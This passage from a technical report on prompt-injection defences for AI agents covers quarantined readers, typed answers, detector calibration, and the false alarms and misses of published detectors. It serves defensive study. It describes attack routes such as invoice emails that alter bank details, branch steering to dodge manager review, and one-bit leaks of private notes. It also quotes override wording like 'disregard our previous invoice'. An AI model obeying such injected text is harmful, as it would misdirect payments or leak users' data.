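The three cheaper models together used about two-thirds more tokens than Opus but cost less at June 2026 prices. The results are encouraging, but zero false alarms in 295 inputs shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Only 95 of the harmful inputs were prompt injections, and their harmless counterparts were the same conversations with the injection removed. The test therefore doesn't show how often the gate would block ordinary text that resembles an attack.

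The quarantined reader can fail too. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, has the reader return its answer in a fixed format. A reader that can't complete the task is instructed to return an explicit failure value if the format has one. Without such a value, a reader asked for the amount in an email that contains none can only invent a number or break the format. The pipeline can treat a failure value or a malformed record the same way as an answer below the confidence floor.

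### How much a restricted answer can carry

A quarantined reader protects the acting model only if its answer can't carry the injection. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) therefore allows the reader to return only values of a few data types, such as a choice from a fixed set, and no free text. The reader may return a record with several fields if each field has one of these types. Nikolić and colleagues let the acting model ask any question about a masked element, but it must choose the answer's type in advance: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date or a choice from a list. Software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the type.

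The number of possible answers limits how much information the attacker can send. If a format allows n answers, one answer carries at most log₂ n bits. The table applies this to formats that an invoice reader might use.

| Format | Example | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is this an invoice? | 2 | 1 |
| Multiple choice | Invoice, reminder, credit note or other | 4 | 2 |
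| Date | Due date within a year | 365 | 8.5 |
| Amount | 0.00 to 99,999.99 euros | 10 million | 23 |
| Short text | Up to 40 characters for a remark | about 10⁷⁹ | 263 |

The jump in the last row matters because text can contain an instruction that a model understands. "Also set bank to", followed by a space and a 22-character German account number, is only 39 characters long. An amount can't contain such an instruction, so a limit on length is much weaker than a limit on type. The designer also has to write the options of a multiple-choice question, because options copied from the email, such as attachment names, would bring the attacker's text back in.

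Some tasks require the reader to return text. On GitLab, an agent restricted to typed answers solved most tasks but couldn't answer questions such as which feature a user had requested. When Nikolić and colleagues let the reader return text that the user had approved, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without protection. This approach relies on the user to recognise malicious text. If the text only needs to be displayed, the dual-LLM pattern avoids this problem by storing the text in a variable.

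### Valid fields with false values

A format check can confirm that 41,800.00 is an amount but not that the company owes it. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the attacker can make the reader return any value of the right type. The attacker could change the answer to "Is this issue critical?" from no to yes, which may only waste time. The consequences are more serious when the agent has to find one item among several, because the attacker can make the reader identify the wrong one. To guard against this, the agent can ask about every candidate instead of stopping at the first match, and treat more than one match as a sign of tampering.

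Summaries of many items are harder to manipulate if the reader handles each item in a separate call, because an injection in one item can then change only the output for that item. For example, if an agent counts the positive ratings across 200 reviews, one injected review shifts the result by half a percentage point, but if the reader sees all 200 together, that review could cause it to misreport every one.

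A false value can also select a harmful action that the plan already allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this Branch Steering. Suppose the plan is to pay invoices under 5,000 euros automatically and ask a manager about larger ones. An attacker who gets the reader to return 4,999 euros avoids the manager's review without changing the plan. The confidence floor gives little protection, since an injection may also raise the confidence. The pipeline needs to compare the amount with a source that the attacker didn't write, such as the purchase order.

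### Flag and floor together

The table shows how the company might respond to the supplier's email, using the floor of 0.95 that followed from its costs.

| Flag | Reader's confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.95 or more | Software compares the amount with the purchase order and passes it to the acting model |
| Down | Under 0.95, or no valid answer | A clerk reads the invoice and, if it is unclear, asks the supplier |
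| Up | 0.95 or more | The pipeline holds the email and the record, and a clerk checks both, calling the supplier on the number already on file |
| Up | Under 0.95, or no valid answer | The pipeline holds the email and discards the record, and a clerk starts again from the original |
| No verdict | Any | The pipeline runs the detector once more, then treats the email as flagged |

The original email, with no flag and a confidence of 0.94, falls in the second row, so a clerk spends a minute or two on it. If there is a flag, high confidence never releases the amount, because the attacker may have influenced it. Confidence then affects only whether the record is worth keeping for comparison. The clerk calls the phone number on file because replying to a suspicious email, or calling a number in it, may reach the attacker.

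### When either signal is enough

A pipeline that can only hold an email or let it through needs a rule for combining the two signals. It can hold the email if either signal is bad, or only if both are. Suppose the flag misses 30% of injected emails and goes up for 2% of harmless ones, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the floor lets through 60% of the injected emails and stops 5% of the harmless ones. The figures for the floor are invented. If the two signals make their errors independently, the rates multiply:

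- If either signal is enough, the pipeline misses 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of injected emails and holds 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% of harmless ones.
- If both are necessary, it misses 1 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 72% of injected emails and holds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of harmless ones.

For the company with 20 injected and 1,000 harmless emails, this gives the following averages.

| Rule | Injected emails missed | Harmless emails held |
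|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 6 | 20 |
| Floor alone | 12 | 50 |
| Either is enough | 3.6 | 69 |
| Both are necessary | 14.4 | 1 |

Requiring both signals to hold an email makes little sense here, because the flag and the floor catch different problems, and an email with only one would pass. Holding the email on either signal avoids this, but a clerk then has to read more than three times as many harmless emails as with the flag alone.

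### Why the simple product fails

The multiplication is valid only if the flag's errors are independent of the floor's, both among injected emails and among harmless ones. Suppose instead that half of the injected emails are crude and half are polished, and that the signals are independent within each half.

| Injected emails | Flag misses | Floor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 10% | 30% | 3% |
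| Polished | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| All | 30% | 60% | 24% |

Each signal has the same overall error rate as before, but together they miss 24% of attacks instead of 18%, because the polished emails are harder for both to catch. An attacker who notices which emails succeed will send only polished ones, and the combined miss rate will rise to 45%. In the worst case for the original mix, the floor passes every email that the flag misses, so together they miss 30%, the same as the flag alone.

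There are good reasons to expect such a correlation. An injection that looks like an ordinary remark, such as a note that the accounts team has verified the total, may get a low attack score and leave the reader's confidence high. The risk is probably greater if the detector and the reader use the same underlying model. Correlation is less of a problem for harmless emails. If badly scanned invoices trigger both the flag and the floor, the two signals overlap, and the share of harmless emails held on either signal falls from 6.9% towards 5%.

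Canary's vote has the same weakness. If each of its three detectors missed 10% of attacks, at least two would miss the same attack 2.8% of the time if their misses were independent, but 10% of the time if all three missed the same attacks. GitHub Next uses models from different companies to reduce this overlap and lists the tracking of correlated failures as future work.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how closely the errors of a flag and a floor are related. An operator can easily measure this by running the same injected test emails through both controls and counting how many pass both. The share that pass both can then replace the estimate made by multiplying the two controls' separate miss rates.

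### Isolation by design

Unlike scoring, which is meant to detect attacks, isolation by design limits what an attack can do even if nobody detects it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six design patterns on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

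One pattern is to fix the plan before reading anything untrusted. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the assistant first writes down a plan to read the calendar and send an email to the manager's address. An injection in a calendar entry can then change the text of the email but not the recipient. An invoice assistant could similarly fix the payee before opening the email, by taking the account number from the supplier's record, though the attacker could still influence the amount. This pattern works for any wording of the injection and requires no threshold, calibration or base rate.

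Isolation can also fail to protect private data. Dongol examined 25 small example agents with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. An agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than the same plan would reveal with a model that never obeys untrusted content. In one example, the planner never sees the attacker's email. A quarantined model reads it along with the user's private notes and writes an answer, which the planner's program sends as a reply. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes, so the program sends them to the attacker even though every step follows the plan.

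Software can stop this leak by tagging the private values and refusing to send anything derived from them, but this also blocks the honest reply. The tags also fail if the quarantined model's answer only decides whether the program sends a 1 or a 0. Neither number is private, so the attacker learns one bit about the notes each time. An invoice reader needs only the email, so its designer can avoid the problem more simply by withholding everything else. The proofs in Dongol cover only leaks, not a wrong payment that reveals nothing.

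The drawbacks of isolation seem to depend a great deal on the task. Nikolić and colleagues tested masking with typed answers on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Three recent models completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, and the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. In a separate test, none of the strengthened attacks from WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, succeeded.

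Hagag and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they tested a dual-LLM defence on software projects in which several agents fixed issues at once. A quarantined model summarised the output of every tool for the agents. In tests without an attack, the share of issues resolved fell by 9.2 percentage points from a baseline of 55.5% (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.0 points). They attribute the drop to the summaries, which leave the agents with poorer information.

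The same experiment gives only weak evidence about the protection. The success rate of a compromised agent fell from 72% to 48%, but with 50 runs per condition the intervals overlap, and Hagag and colleagues do not mark the difference as significant. The defence also isn't designed to stop this attack, because the compromised agent received its secret orders directly in its prompt, not through a tool's output. The experiment did not test the defence against indirect prompt injection. The defence's reader also returned free text, so it lacked the guarantee that typed fields provide, although it was told to leave out instructions and add a warning if something looked suspicious. For an invoice reader that returns an amount and a date, the results for typed answers are probably a better guide to the defence's drawbacks.

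## Which injections the flag catches and misses

In tests, a detector's catch rate depends heavily on the kind of injection and on the text around it. A detector that stops nearly all attacks of one kind can miss nearly all attacks of another. The fixed 70% catch rate given to the company's detector in the examples so far is therefore a simplification.

*Confidently Wrong* measured this for three published detectors, the second version of ProtectAI's detector and Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models. The study set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text. The attacks included jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and direct injections, which stand alone with no document around them. The rest were indirect injections, which placed an instruction at the end of an email or table. Some of these instructions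 inserted a scam or misinformation, and others overrode the user's task, for example by making the model reply in emoji or another language. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
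| Task overrides in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |

All three detectors do well on jailbreak prompts, which resemble the data their developers built them for, and badly on task overrides. A fifth set contained only harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, and the detectors flagged 13% to 46% of them. An email with a hidden instruction about bank details would probably fall between the last two rows of the table, since it both attempts fraud and changes the task.

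The detectors seem to respond more to harmful content than to the presence of an instruction. In a further experiment, harmlessly worded instructions inside documents got an average attack score of 0.07 from ProtectAI's detector and 0.005 or less from Meta's. Some of these misses follow from Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition of an attack, which requires an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. A line asking for the answer in Spanish doesn't meet that definition, but the assistant may still obey it.

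### Misses with scores near zero

An operator might hope that the missed injections score just under the threshold, so that lowering it slightly would catch them. To check this, *Confidently Wrong* defines the severity of a detector's misses as

S = (1 / m) × Σ (1 − p), summed over the m missed attacks,

where p is the attack score. Three missed attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.010 give a severity of 0.995, while misses that all scored 0.4 would give 0.6. In every case with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00. The missed attacks therefore had average scores of about 0.01 or less.

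If the company runs one of these detectors at the common default threshold of 0.5, lowering it to 0.1 catches none of these attacks, because they all score below 0.028, the highest of the three thresholds in the test. Sending doubtful emails to a clerk, say those scoring between 0.1 and 0.5, doesn't help either, because the missed attacks score too low to count as doubtful.

Severity is high partly because of those low thresholds, as the paper acknowledges. A missed attack scores below the threshold t by definition, so severity always exceeds 1 − t. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, t was 0.004, so severity had to exceed 0.996. A severity near 1 can't show by itself that a still lower threshold would fail. Whether it would fail depends on how many harmless documents have equally low scores.

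At the thresholds taken from harmless prompts, ProtectAI's detector also flagged 40% of the harmless emails and tables. The study then set new thresholds that flagged 1% of these documents, as a careful operator would try to do. The table gives the results for task overrides.

| Detector | Missed at the old threshold | False alarms at the old threshold | Missed at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
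| ProtectAI v2 | 69% | 39.7% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 69% | 14.5% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 97% | 2.7% | 100% |

Even with better-placed thresholds, the detectors miss nearly all injections, because their scores don't reliably rank injected documents above clean ones. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. However, all these documents came from BIPIA, and half of those the study measured had 19 tokens or fewer, so a long email might produce different scores.

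### A calibration error that hides the misses

The usual calibration check may not reveal the problem. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an expected calibration error of only 0.062 on documents with scams or misinformation, but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone.

The gap arises mostly because the pooled figure averages the 60 attacks with 778 harmless documents, 85% of which scored below 0.004. A perfect detector would give every attack a score of 1, so an error of 0.907 means that the attacks scored 0.093 on average. At a threshold of 0.5, the model could catch at most 19% of them, since a larger share would raise the average above 0.093. Spreading the attacks' error over all 838 documents gives 60 × 0.907 / 838, or about 0.065, which is close to the pooled figure.

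*Confidently Wrong* proves that if a detector gives m attacks scores near zero, those attacks add at most m / N to the pooled error of N texts. The rarer attacks are, the better the pooled error looks. When one email in a thousand is an attack, a useless detector that scores every email 0 has a calibration error of only 0.001. An operator with labelled attacks should calculate the error on those attacks separately, or count how many the detector misses.

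### A judge with a badly placed threshold

The same study tried a general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge and computed the attack score from its token probabilities. With a threshold set using harmless prompts, the judge missed 81% of the task overrides, a higher share than two of the three dedicated detectors missed. Yet it ranked texts well, with an AUROC of 0.909, and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. The threshold was too high for this kind of text, and an operator could lower it considerably before the false-alarm rate reached 1%.

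It is unclear how many attacks a new threshold would recover. *Confidently Wrong* treats the failure as purely a calibration problem, but a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good catch rate when false alarms are kept low. Liu tested the same Qwen model with a different prompt and a broader set of BIPIA's attacks. The model had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 14.9% of the injections, even though Liu had set the threshold on BIPIA's own harmless texts. A new threshold would probably help the judge more than it helped ProtectAI's detector, but perhaps not by much.

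### Whether the missed injections work

A missed injection does no harm if the model ignores it. *Confidently Wrong* gave the injected documents to two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and 3B, and asked for a summary. Software judged whether an injection had worked when it could, for instance by finding emoji in the reply, and a judge model decided the rest. The injections worked 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one, and those that asked for emoji worked every time.

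The injections that ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed were about as likely to work (38 to 44%) as the ones they caught (37 to 46%). These two detectors missed 53 to 68% of the injections that worked, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model missed 97 to 98%.

These target models are small and old, and nobody had told them to ignore instructions in documents. A summary full of emoji would also do the company little harm. Still, the result suggests that an injection can be too subtle for the detector to catch and yet work on the model.

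### Testing on what agents read

An agent's detector mostly reads lists of transactions, calendar records and confirmations, which look little like the documents in BIPIA. Liu built a test from such tool outputs for fifteen detectors and two judges. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had planted injections in the data, so all 339 outputs from the 97 tasks were harmless.

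To get injected outputs, Liu planted an attack wherever the benchmark allows one, ran the same calls again and counted an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack's exact words. But AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it formats an output, so for one of the attacks the search missed every output that carried it, and they were all labelled harmless. If a detector had correctly flagged those outputs, the flags would have counted as false alarms.

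Another 1,533 harmless outputs came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu took instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which sellers on a marketplace can write. The table shows the share of injections that seven of the detectors caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
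|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo, so a company that chose the detector with the best published BIPIA score would have picked one of the worst for AgentDojo's tasks. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with fifteen detectors.

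Horizon-Labs' detector led both agent benchmarks but missed most of the injections on BIPIA, whose emails and tables may be closer to an invoice inbox than a bank's transaction records are. The good scores on AgentDojo are also partly due to its attacks, which openly address the model and tell it to disregard its instructions. Prompt Guard 2 looks for this kind of attack, which may explain why it does so much better on AgentDojo than on BIPIA.

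### Training data and the form of the text

PIGuard and Horizon-Labs' detector are the only two of the fifteen whose developers publish enough training data to check. In PIGuard's training data, Liu found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. None of the attacks in the test half appeared, and the 95.1% catch rate comes from that half alone. PIGuard had therefore learned to recognise instructions that BIPIA's software inserts into a particular kind of email or table, rather than simply memorising the test attacks. Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is standard practice, but the score is then weak evidence of how well a detector works on other text.

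PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, but only as short prompts. When InjecAgent's instructions appeared in product names in τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those with an instruction it had not. Training on an instruction's wording did not improve detection here, where the surrounding text was unfamiliar. This is fairly weak evidence because only nine instructions were new to PIGuard.

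Horizon-Labs' training data includes five public datasets with instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched these datasets for attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo and InjecAgent and found none, although the search could find only exact copies. Horizon-Labs' lead on the agent benchmarks therefore seems to come from training on text of the same form. Wolf Defender's result on AgentDojo is harder to interpret because its developers report testing it on a benchmark made from AgentDojo's attacks and have not published its training data.

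### Disagreement about what counts as a miss

Some of the misses in Liu would not count as misses in *Confidently Wrong*. BIPIA includes injected instructions to do harmless things unrelated to the user's task, such as recommending a book. *Confidently Wrong* leaves them out because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. In an earlier version that included them, attacked and clean documents had almost the same average score.

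Liu keeps these instructions, which are the hardest group for almost every method to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%. Including them makes the detectors look worse on BIPIA, but the misses that remain without them look more serious.

Liu's choice seems better for an assistant with tools. An instruction to recommend a book is harmless, but an assistant that follows it has let a stranger choose its task. The same instruction hardly matters for a reader that returns only an amount and a date, and flagging it would only give a clerk more work.

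### Harmless outputs that stop a task

A false alarm can stop the user's whole task, so Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless tool outputs. The table uses each detector's default threshold of 0.5. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a bank's confirmation that it had updated a password.

| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked |
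|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

False alarms add up over a task's tool outputs, as they do over the windows of a long email. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 tool outputs each. If ProtectAI's detector had an independent 30.1% chance of flagging each output, it would block about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699^3.5). The measured share was 69.1%.

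False-positive rates are much more stable than catch rates. Their rank correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so a detector that over-flags one kind of tool output will probably over-flag another. However, false-positive rates on ordinary prose are a poor guide to those on tool outputs. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. An operator should therefore measure false positives on the agent's own tool outputs, which requires no attack examples.

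False alarms are sometimes easy to reduce. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and when Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other", false alarms fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Liu's attacks were fixed texts. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to a detector can defeat most of the detectors tested, so the catch rates are best read as upper limits. The false-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker.

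### What a filter adds to a current model

A flag's value also depends on how often the model would obey an injection without it, and the best current models rarely do. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives results with and without its "probes", which inspect tool results before the model acts and flag apparent injections. Shade, an adaptive testing tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attack attempts in each scenario. In the computer-use scenarios, the model operates a graphical screen. All the models in the table reasoned before answering.

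| Model and setting | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
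| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In coding, the probes stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against either Opus model. That is a gain of almost 5 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and less than half a point for Opus 5. Opus 5 without probes did better than Opus 4.8 with them, so replacing the model helped more than adding the filter. The probes made almost no difference for Mythos 5, and the rise from 8 to 11 broken scenarios is presumably due to chance.

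An attacker who can keep trying succeeds more often than the per-attempt percentages suggest. With 200 tries per scenario, Shade still broke 4 of the 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 with probes. Success rates were much higher in a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, attackers in that test succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

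For browsing, Anthropic tested its "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Attack success fell from 31.5% to 0.08% against Opus 4.8, and from 3.70% to zero in 1,290 attempts against Opus 5. The probes alone achieved much smaller reductions in the other settings, so checking outgoing actions may contribute a great deal. Without a browser result for each layer, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction comes from the flag. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently, but it gives no measurement of this.

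Other developers publish less. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors. Anthropic's card compares several companies' models on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks selected from a public competition. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others may have had some. A flag that catches these attacks would prevent more successful injections on a model like Luna than on Opus 5.

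The trend has continued since July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on all its injection tests. Small models, which an operator might prefer as quarantined readers because they are cheap, have improved too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, though it remained weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark. Most of these tests ran without the production filters, so they measure the model's own resistance.

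A rough calculation shows how this changes the case for a flag. Suppose one email in a thousand contains an injection as effective as those in the coding test, and each success costs the company 4,180 euros. Suppose also that the filter flags 1% of harmless emails, an invented rate, since Anthropic gives none with these results. For every 1,000 emails, the probes would then save about 206 euros with Opus 4.8 and raise ten false alarms, so they would be worth using if each false alarm cost less than about 21 euros. With Opus 5, the saving is about 16 euros and the limit falls to 1.60 euros, which pays for perhaps three minutes of a clerk's time. If a hijacked assistant could lose ten times as much money, the limit for Opus 5 would rise to 16 euros.

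## False alarms and over-refusal

In the last calculation, a false alarm took a few minutes of a clerk's time, which is right only if a clerk looks at the email. If the pipeline discards the email instead, an honest supplier goes unpaid and the user may never find out why. Over-refusal occurs when a safeguard stops the whole system from doing a legitimate task. Much of it comes from over-defence, a detector's tendency to flag harmless text that resembles an attack. The confidence floor adds to over-refusal each time it withholds a correct answer.

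Language models themselves also refuse legitimate requests, but people can often recover by wording the request more clearly. Shire and Kim point out that a block in front of the model is final, because the input never reaches the model. A better acting model therefore doesn't reduce over-defence. A blocked action is also easier to recover from than a blocked input. The agents that Hagag and colleagues tested learned which action the monitor had blocked and usually found another way. An agent can't do that when an invoice is blocked, because it never sees the invoice.

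### Why harmless text triggers a flag

Words such as "ignore" and "disregard" are much more common in injections than in ordinary text, so a detector can do well on its training data by reacting to these words alone. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI's second detector put most of its attention weight on "ignore" and labelled the question an injection.

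This shortcut is easy to inspect in one of Shire and Kim's detectors, a logistic regression that gives each word or pair of words a weight. Setting aside very common words such as "the", some of the largest weights towards "injection" belonged to "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". Of the 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim took from public collections, 22.7% also contained words like "disregard" or "instructions". A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking got an attack score of 0.85.

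Security manuals can trigger false alarms because they have to quote attacks to explain them. A reader can tell from the surrounding page that the attack is an example, but a detector that scans a few words or sentences at a time may receive only the quotation. The quoted text is the same as in a real attack, so no detector could tell the two apart without more context.

Ordinary imperatives also cause false alarms. Shire and Kim marked the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as "act as a" or "run the following script". Their DeBERTa detector flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the others. A supplier correcting a mistake might write "please disregard our previous invoice and pay the attached one". The sentence is addressed to the accounts department, but it has the same main verb and word order as a typical injection.

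Pattern lists are no safer. The pattern list that Shire and Kim used for comparison caught only 3.5% of the injections in their ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of their harmless prompts on security topics.

Some false alarms come from markup rather than instructions. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects. Liu found that the flagged passages were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and removing the markup lowered the rate to 5.6%.

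### NotInject and PIGuard

Li and Liu built NotInject, which seems to be the earliest dataset for measuring over-defence in injection detectors. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then used the remaining trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. Li and Liu checked the sentences by hand.

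The table shows how often several detectors flagged these sentences. It also shows their results on other harmless prompts and on attacks.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
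| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Llama Guard 3 looks best in the first column because it rarely flags anything, including attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would score perfectly on NotInject, so the score means little without the catch rate.

The last row is Li and Liu's own detector. They first called it InjecGuard, and the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025 under the new name, as *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its training includes a remedy for over-defence with four steps:

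1. Train a detector in the usual way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the biased tokens.
4. Add these sentences to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

Li and Liu measured what each part of the training contributed. The catch rate in the third row follows from the average they report.

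| Training | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With extra attacks in formats such as CSV and HTML | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Then further training on the 1,000 sentences | 31.9% | 74.8% |
| Instead, training from scratch with the 1,000 sentences | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks made up 435 of about 77,000 training texts, but they raised the false-alarm rate on harmless sentences by 11 percentage points. Training from scratch more than reversed this increase without lowering the catch rate. An existing method against shortcuts reduced false alarms almost as much, but the catch rate fell to 65.5%.

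PIGuard nevertheless shows how poorly a low NotInject figure predicts false alarms elsewhere. In Liu's replay of agent tasks, it was among the detectors that stopped the largest number of harmless tasks. The NotInject sentences are short prompts, not tool outputs or emails. Li and Liu themselves warn that the dataset may underestimate over-defence in specialised fields such as finance.

### Near-perfect scores and one prompt in three

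Shire and Kim's benchmark, PIDS-Bench, tests detectors on harmless prompts written by people. They selected 872 public prompts from three collections of conversations and instructions by topic, such as security or system prompt design, without looking at how any detector classified them. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts to resemble attacks. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 prompts from both groups and agreed on whether each was harmless in all but one case. The first reviewer confirmed 197 as harmless.

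The table shows the false-alarm rates at a threshold of 0.5 for three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. DistilBERT is a smaller language model than DeBERTa.

| Harmless text | DeBERTa (F1 0.988) | DistilBERT (F1 0.983) | Logistic regression (F1 0.966) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Public prompts on security topics | 31.4% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| Prompts written to resemble attacks | 48.1% | 48.4% | 33.2% |

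The problem doesn't show up in the F1 scores because they were measured on held-out data similar to the training data. A developer who tested only on such data would expect the DeBERTa detector to flag about one harmless prompt in eighty, but it flags almost one in three of the public prompts on security topics.

Shire and Kim then tried every threshold and found none, for any of the three detectors, that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest average false-alarm rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the logistic regression. The lowest rate in any of the ten training runs of the two neural detectors was 12.3%.

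Moving the threshold achieves little because most harmless prompts score close to 0 or 1. In one training run of the DeBERTa detector, 62.8% of the 1,472 harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore lower the false-alarm rate only from about 37% to 32%. Temperature scaling made the detectors' scores better calibrated on ordinary text, but it can't change which texts score above 0.5, so the false alarms at that threshold stayed the same.

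Detectors from other developers show the same trade-off. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 8.3% of the public prompts, but its F1 was 0.904 because it missed more attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 10.2% and missed well over half the attacks.

PIDS-Bench is a stress set, so a 31% false-alarm rate on it doesn't mean a detector would block 31% of normal traffic. If 1% of a company's harmless messages resembled the public prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test prompts, the DeBERTa detector would flag about 1.5% of harmless messages. At a security firm where the share is 20%, it would flag about 7%. Operators need to estimate this share from their own messages, since it will differ widely between an invoice inbox and a security help desk.

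### Training on harder examples

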